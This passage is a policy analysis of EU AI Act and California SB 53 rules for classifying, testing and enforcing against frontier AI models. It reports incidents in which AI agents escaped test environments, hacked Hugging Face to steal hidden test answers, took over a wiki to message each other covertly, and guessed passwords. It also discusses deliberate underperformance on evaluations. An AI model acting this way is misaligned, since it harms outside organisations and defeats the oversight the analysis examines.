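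They chose the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising scores that tend to rise and fall together. They first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. The method then finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. In the example this sum accounted for 69% of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. Converted back to ordinary test scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

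Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

An illustrative calculation used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the cut-off at 0.99. For a November 2024 version of Mistral Large, the sum is 2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25, or about 0.93. With unrounded weights it is 0.94, just under the cut-off.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | High-impact? |
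|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 | Yes |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 | No |

The compute threshold and the benchmark cut-off classify two of these models differently. Llama 3.1-405B is well above the compute threshold but well below the benchmark cut-off, while DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold but well above the cut-off. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the benchmark score classified both more accurately.

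It is less convincing for a model near the cut-off. Mistral Large would have crossed the cut-off with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is three or four of that test's 198 questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors to the scores. With a typical error of 2.5 points on each test, which they consider large, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. But errors of that size would typically shift a model's total by about 0.13, and Mistral Large was only 0.05 below the cut-off, so they could move it across even if the overall ranking barely changed.

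Mistakes in running the tests can do more damage. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Llama-2-7b, a small and much older model, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on the hardest mathematics, which is almost certainly another error. Such scores also helped to set the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known failures and say a real version would need far more rigour.

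One proposal is to save money by testing in stages. A model scoring below an illustrative threshold of 65% on MMLU-Pro would be cleared at once, and models that score higher would go on to harder and more expensive tests. This design is weak because a single low score is enough to end the inquiry, even if the score was deliberately lowered.

### Weak for Brussels, strong for customers

A provider contesting the status has an incentive to make its model look weak to the Commission. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect commercial pressure to keep providers honest, since a poor score on a well-known test also puts off buyers. They would also forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and would let the regulator's result prevail if the regulator got much better performance with the same methods.

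Concern for its reputation deters a company from submitting a low score only if buyers see that score, and nothing in Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a provider's evidence. A company could also truthfully advertise a high score and send the Commission a lower one, because scores depend on how the model is tested. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate set-ups, which might give the model 32 worked examples and eight attempts at each question. Their own procedure allows one attempt and no examples. A company could likewise send the Commission the cautious end of a forecast range and investors the optimistic end.

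The duty to correct misleading information offers some protection, but only if someone notices the discrepancy. Rivals would be well placed to notice it, because they follow each other's claims closely and would resent a competitor escaping duties they still bear. However, they cannot help while the Commission keeps the arguments and its decisions private. Deliberate underperformance in the tests themselves is a separate problem and is harder to detect.

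### When rivals move ahead

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, and the guidelines state that this standard is not fixed. A model can therefore fall below it without changing, when other companies release better models.

In the data from Hobbhahn and colleagues, nine of the 33 models are in the class when GPT-4o is the reference. If the regulator made o1-preview the reference instead, only o1-preview and o3-mini would remain. The other seven would leave the class even though their capabilities had not changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the cut-off every six months, and they expect some models to lose the classification each time it rises.

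There is a case for this. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission cited "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as a reason the class may change. Hospitals, banks and software companies might have learned to cope with the abilities of last year's models. An attacker who can use a better model also gains little from an older one. And a small class lets the Commission's staff concentrate on the models whose dangers people understand least.

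The argument about attackers holds only if they can use the better model. If the newest models refuse to help with a biological weapon and an older one can be prompted to help, the older one is the greater danger, whatever its rank, yet its provider would no longer have the extra duties. A model that can give an undergraduate real help with a pathogen can still do so after stronger models are released.

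In another Joint Research Centre study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. He proposes a "dual trigger", which would classify models on both general capability and tests for particular harms, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The harm tests could have a fixed pass mark, so that a model would not pass merely because its rivals had improved.

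The study describes the trigger as a "combination" of the two kinds of evidence and does not make clear whether either would be enough alone. Its testing plan suggests that evidence of capability would usually come first. Every model would undergo a capability test that needs few resources and a check for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Only models that did well on the capability test, or that were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine, would definitely go on to the detailed safety tests. A general-purpose model with mediocre scores on the capability test but unexpectedly strong virology skills could therefore be cleared without being tested on virology.

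Vanschoren also describes the safety tests as immature and limited in coverage, and says those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some of the tests, including AILuminate, a set from the industry group MLCommons, measure how well a model resists dangerous requests. Refusing such requests is a safeguard, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. A good result on such a test should therefore not remove a model from the class, although a bad result could help to place one in it. The pass marks may also change, since Vanschoren suggests that the six-monthly updates to tests and thresholds should probably extend to the safety benchmarks.

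## What the EU status requires, and how the Commission checks compliance

A provider whose model has systemic-risk status takes on four extra duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text kept by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets them out. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm
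- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against attack

These duties do not require a provider to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The status requires the provider to assess how dangerous the model is but does not itself grade the danger, so the provider still makes the first judgement.

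Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, a provider can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a formal standard must convince the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

### Companies still write their own risk tiers

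The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the Code that covers these models. A company that signs it must write a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, normally by what a model can do, and must decide which level of risk it will accept. The company also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. This is still self-classification, because the company also judges whether a model has reached a tier, as Anthropic did with CB-1 and CB-2.

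The Code largely builds on what developers were already doing. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an example framework for signatories. It includes sections on which risks to accept and on "estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework it had used since 2023 and added a second document explaining how its practices fit the Code.

The main change is that a regulator, the AI Office, now receives each signatory's framework and a report on each model, so its staff can compare the company's tiers with its test results. The forecasts could also give the AI Office a reason to question changes, for example if a company expected to pass a tier in 2027 and then rewrites that tier in 2026. But the Code has no common set of tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third, and a company can make its own criteria easier to meet if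 it can justify the wording.

The Code is stricter about how companies test. A provider that wants a low grade can get one by testing its model half-heartedly, so it matters how well the provider elicits, or brings out, the model's full capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and it has to match what people who might misuse the model could manage. That can mean giving the model better tools, more computing time per answer or extra training. Signatories must also use methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers. A breach is hard to prove because someone would probably have to repeat the test with more effort and get a higher score.

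### When an outsider has to test the model

Signatories must therefore also have independent external evaluators assess the model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators need relevant expertise and strict security. Signatories must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

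A company can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the Code's process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The exception for similar models avoids repeating months of work for a minor update. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it based its classification of Opus 5.5 on Mythos 5.1. The exception should be hard to claim for a new flagship model, which normally scores higher than its predecessors. But the company makes the comparison, and a low score can now also exempt a model from outside testing.

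The other exception depends on what counts as a reasonable effort to find an evaluator. The company sets the timetable, the fee and the contract terms, so it could make an offer that no good evaluator would accept. Even when it finds an evaluator, the company makes the choice and usually pays for the work.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The Code requires outside testing but Article 55 does not, so a company that has not signed can propose an alternative.

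### What the Commission can demand

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had enforcement powers, including those the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists: to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. It can also make a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

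The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum would be 30% of turnover. A company can also be fined without breaching Article 55. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Without that rule, a company might benefit from hiding a bad test result.

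Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. In May, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI was offering access but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. In June, Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model, which the Commission had been seeking access to for months.

The Commission may not be able to make full use of its new powers. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*, the EU's technology chief announced a call to expand the EU's capacity for evaluating models, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having it running by 2027. Until then, the Commission may have to rely heavily on appointed experts and on what companies tell it. It also has some independent sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission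 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on those companies' models.

### How the Commission tests a company's model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for the European Commission's own evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation does not name the tactics its rules could prevent, but most are easy to infer.

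| Rule | Gaming it guards against |
|---|---|
| Access can include the model's weights (its parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure | Showing the Commission a weaker or more cautious model than the real one |
| Access can include everything the provider's employees have, and more | Hiding internal versions that lack safeguards |
| The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection | Slowing the service until long tests become impractical |
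| The Commission can have logging of its tests switched off | Learning the test questions and preparing the model for them |
| The Commission must check appointed experts' ties to AI companies | Influencing an evaluator through contracts or shared staff |
| The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings | Continuing to sell a dangerous model while the case drags on |
| The Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days for replying to its preliminary findings, and the reply can have at most 50 pages | Delaying the case or burying it in paper |
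| The Commission can reopen a closed case that rested on misleading information | Ending an investigation with a false account |

Access to the weights is the most important of these. Through an ordinary online connection, the Commission would see only what the company's servers send back, and could not tell whether a filter had changed an answer or another model had written it. Anthropic openly diverted biology questions from Fable 5 to an older model, and a company could secretly do the same to a regulator. With the weights, evaluators can run the model themselves and train it to stop refusing, which shows what it can do without its safeguards. However, the access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a provider could argue that a particular test does not need the weights.

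The Commission can require a provider to stop logging, but only as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Turning off logs protects the test questions, but providers also use logs to notice when a model under test has started attacking someone else's computers. If the Commission tests hacking skills with the provider's logs off, it will need good monitoring of its own.

A recent contract with a provider does not automatically stop an expert from counting as independent. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert had with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the twelve months before the evaluation. Including other providers makes sense because an evaluator who depends on a rival's money may be too harsh. A strict ban on recent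 contracts might rule out many of the people who know how to do this work, since developers are the main customers for it.

The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. This standard makes it hard for a provider to remove a competent critic. A provider could still try to create conflicts of interest in advance by giving small contracts to many evaluators. The twelve-month check covers only the period before the appointment. Experts must remain independent during the appointment, but the regulation does not stop them from joining the provider afterwards.

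Interim measures are the Commission's fastest remedy, which matters because a model may be obsolete before an ordinary investigation ends. The Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act makes the matter urgent. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

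The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each information request, request for access or similar step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### The agents that left their test environments

The first enforcement case concerns accidents in testing. Nobody disputes that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies the rules were written for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, escaped a secure test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing.

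Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with both companies, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The requests covered security, independent outside testing and how companies monitor models after release.

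More incidents came to light that month. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing passwords that it treated as allowed in the test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of software packages.

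The Commission received a report on the wiki incident, but its spokesman would not say when it was filed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the timing matters most, because the incident happened in the spring and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only on 5 September. Article 55 only forbids undue delay in reporting. The specific deadlines come from the Code, although Fortune (2026) attributes deadlines of two days for the most severe incidents and 15 days for others to Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of the Code's deadlines, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

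A wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. A company can therefore classify its own incidents, as it does its own models, and decide that a strange episode with no measurable damage was not serious. The wiki case shows the risk of relying on companies' own reports, since outside researchers found behaviour that OpenAI had not made public.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control of models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI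 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could be delayed until January. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and these incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, Article 55 does not yet cover a model still in the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation",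 built around when a product goes on sale. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The notification rules also partly support it, since a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

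MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that nobody knows how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed environment. The Commission could argue that a model inside Hugging Face's servers is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended. The companies could answer that real-world testing means a planned trial, not an accident. The Commission's argument fits the purpose of the limit better, because people outside the company face the same danger in both cases, though the companies' answer is closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing".

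A court might avoid the question by finding that some of the models were already on the market. The Commission treats later training as development of the same model, so an updated version of a model on sale in the EU may no longer count as pre-market research. That argument is weaker for a model the company has never sold. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

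The Act may cover a model that a company only uses internally. The European Commission has pointed to Recital 97, under which a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives arguments for and against covering internal use. One argument for coverage is that a developer puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU. An American company could respond that only its staff in California use the model.

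Even on this reading, Apollo Research thinks that Article 2(8) exempts work done before any deployment, including pre-training and the later training that improves a base model. A company that uses a research model to write its code every day has probably deployed it, but one that is only testing the model probably has not. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so OpenAI might win on that point even if the Act does cover internal use. Its lawyers could also argue that the attack took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began.

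Two politicians who work closely with the law think it is strong enough. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist but the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the Parliament's working group on AI, told Euronews (2026) that the Act already allows the EU to counter the risks from agents.

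### Reasons to keep a model at home

If the exemption covers everything short of release, a developer can avoid Article 55 by not releasing its strongest model. It could use that model to write software, do research and generate training data for smaller models, while selling only the smaller models. Many of the benefits would reach the market while the most dangerous model stayed outside the rules. Developers already have other reasons to hold models back, such as security and the cost of running them, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when the law was the cause.

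The Commission's remedies are also weakest here, because ordering a company to withdraw a model from the EU market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model in question and is now using another. He wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Cutting access would do more than a recall to prevent another Hugging Face attack.

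A developer could instead release a model in the United States and delay its release in Europe. The Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider first makes it available in the EU, so a provider that sells only elsewhere can argue that the duties have not yet begun. European companies could not use the model to find flaws in their software, while attackers abroad could use it against them. Virkkunen seems to have had this problem in mind when she said that models with strong hacking skills must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them.

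Fear of a fine alone gives a company little reason to stay out of the EU market for long. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its worldwide turnover in the EU. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover then equals 15% of its annual EU sales, or about 55 days' worth, so delaying its whole EU business by more than two months would cost it more in sales than the fine. Delaying one model by a few weeks would cost much less, and could make sense if the company needed time to finish its tests or wanted to see how the Commission treated a rival. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or withheld a frontier model because of the systemic-risk duties.

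## State disclosure laws: the developer classifies and the law holds it to its word

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer writes its own safety framework, grades its own models and publishes a summary of the results. The state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules or misreports what it did. The EU also leaves the first judgement of a model's danger to its provider, but the European Commission can designate the model, test it and order it off the market. SB 53 gives California none of those powers. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's.

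### Who the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute therefore largely settles whether reinforcement learning counts, which the European guidelines leave open, but it does not mention synthetic data or distillation and gives no method for estimating the total.

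A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. It has to use the compute itself, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model apparently falls outside the law. The developer does not have to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold, whereas the EU requires notification within two weeks. California therefore has no reliable way to list the models the law covers.

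Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

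- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. The definition also leaves out risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

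### What a developer has to do

A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

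When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. A system card can serve as the report.

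A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if a law requires reports on them but sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 limits this problem slightly by requiring the framework to describe how the company assesses internal risks. Skipping an assessment promised in the framework would be a violation.

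A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

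Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies when they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but it might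 not protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the statute does not specify how to count violations. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

### No official can change the grade

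Suppose a company's framework puts a model in its top tier if the model can "substantially" help someone make a biological weapon. The company gets mixed test results and decides that the help is not substantial. An official who disagrees cannot move the model up a tier. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the company departed from its framework, or that its published conclusion was materially misleading and either dishonest or unreasonable. The company would probably not be penalised for a lenient judgement made in good faith.

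This makes precise thresholds more important. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic named no result that would have changed its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2. A threshold without such a result is also hard to enforce under SB 53, because nobody can point to a number that the company ignored.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. The statute relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives officials no right to test a model and no routine way to see the evidence behind a transparency report, although the Attorney General can subpoena documents in an investigation. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

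### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute under the law began within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

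OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. One of its earlier, weaker models also already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

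Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the episode shows a weakness in this kind of law. The company wrote an unclear rule, then published its own interpretation of it alongside the disputed model. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

The dispute also gives companies a reason to be less cautious when classifying their models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. If OpenAI had instead classified the model below High, its framework would not have called for the safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Anthropic's precautionary use of the CB-1 label carries a similar legal risk.

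The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been imposed in this or any other case.

### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, a Cal OES official said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

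Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

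Arnold and Llerena think the attack might meet some of these conditions, because the models may have deceived OpenAI and the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also object to the rule's design, because a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, and incident reports are supposed to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected events, security failures and signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, even if nobody was harmed.

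On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) that few days of the legislative session remained. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken its own framework, in which it promises to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading put the models at that level. But another route to Critical depends on finding unknown flaws "of all severity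 levels", and he accepted that this phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the classification, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026). That article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer departs from its framework.

Outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports developers have filed. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential way to submit reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Annual summaries, with names removed, begin in January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

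### Enforcement under older laws

California has pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not mainly through SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and the title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts allow an unfair competition claim to rest on a breach of another statute.

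The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. This part of the case resembles SB 53 because it compares the company's conduct with its public statements. The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so testing dangerous models in a flawed environment could be unlawful even for a company that had never published a framework.

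The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentioned reports in early October that the FTC's probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Later that month the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that it was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

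A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and a false promise in a safety framework could qualify. Consumer law has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can reach developers that SB 53 doesn't cover. But the FTC has to show that the statement mattered to customers, whereas California can penalise a developer for departing from its framework even if no customer read it. A company can also protect itself from a deception claim by publishing less about safety, though SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish.

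### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. Under SB 53, a company can promise never to release a model that scores above a certain level on a virology test, or it can promise merely to "consider relevant test results" before a release, which is almost impossible to violate.

If this incentive is strong, frameworks should have become looser after January 2026, and some did. Anthropic weakened the link between capability levels and its commitments in version 3.0 of its framework, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and it reworded CB-2 in May. OpenAI's February clarification made its safeguards depend on an extra condition. But in July, OpenAI's framework still contained the promise to halt development. That is probably the most burdensome promise in the document, and a company rewriting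 its policy mainly to avoid penalties would have had good reason to remove it.

These examples do not show that the law caused the changes. Companies revised their frameworks before any law required them to have one, and competition also gives them a reason to loosen their commitments. A maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives companies of this size little reason to change their frameworks, although the fear of larger lawsuits might give them a stronger one. A better test would count the firm commitments in every developer's framework before and after January 2026, and compare companies above and below the revenue threshold. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

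Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that a company that weakens its framework now has to do so in public, where anyone can compare the old version with the new one and judge the company's justification. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Public documents also made the Midas Project's complaint possible, since the group could compare OpenAI's framework with the company's report on its new model.

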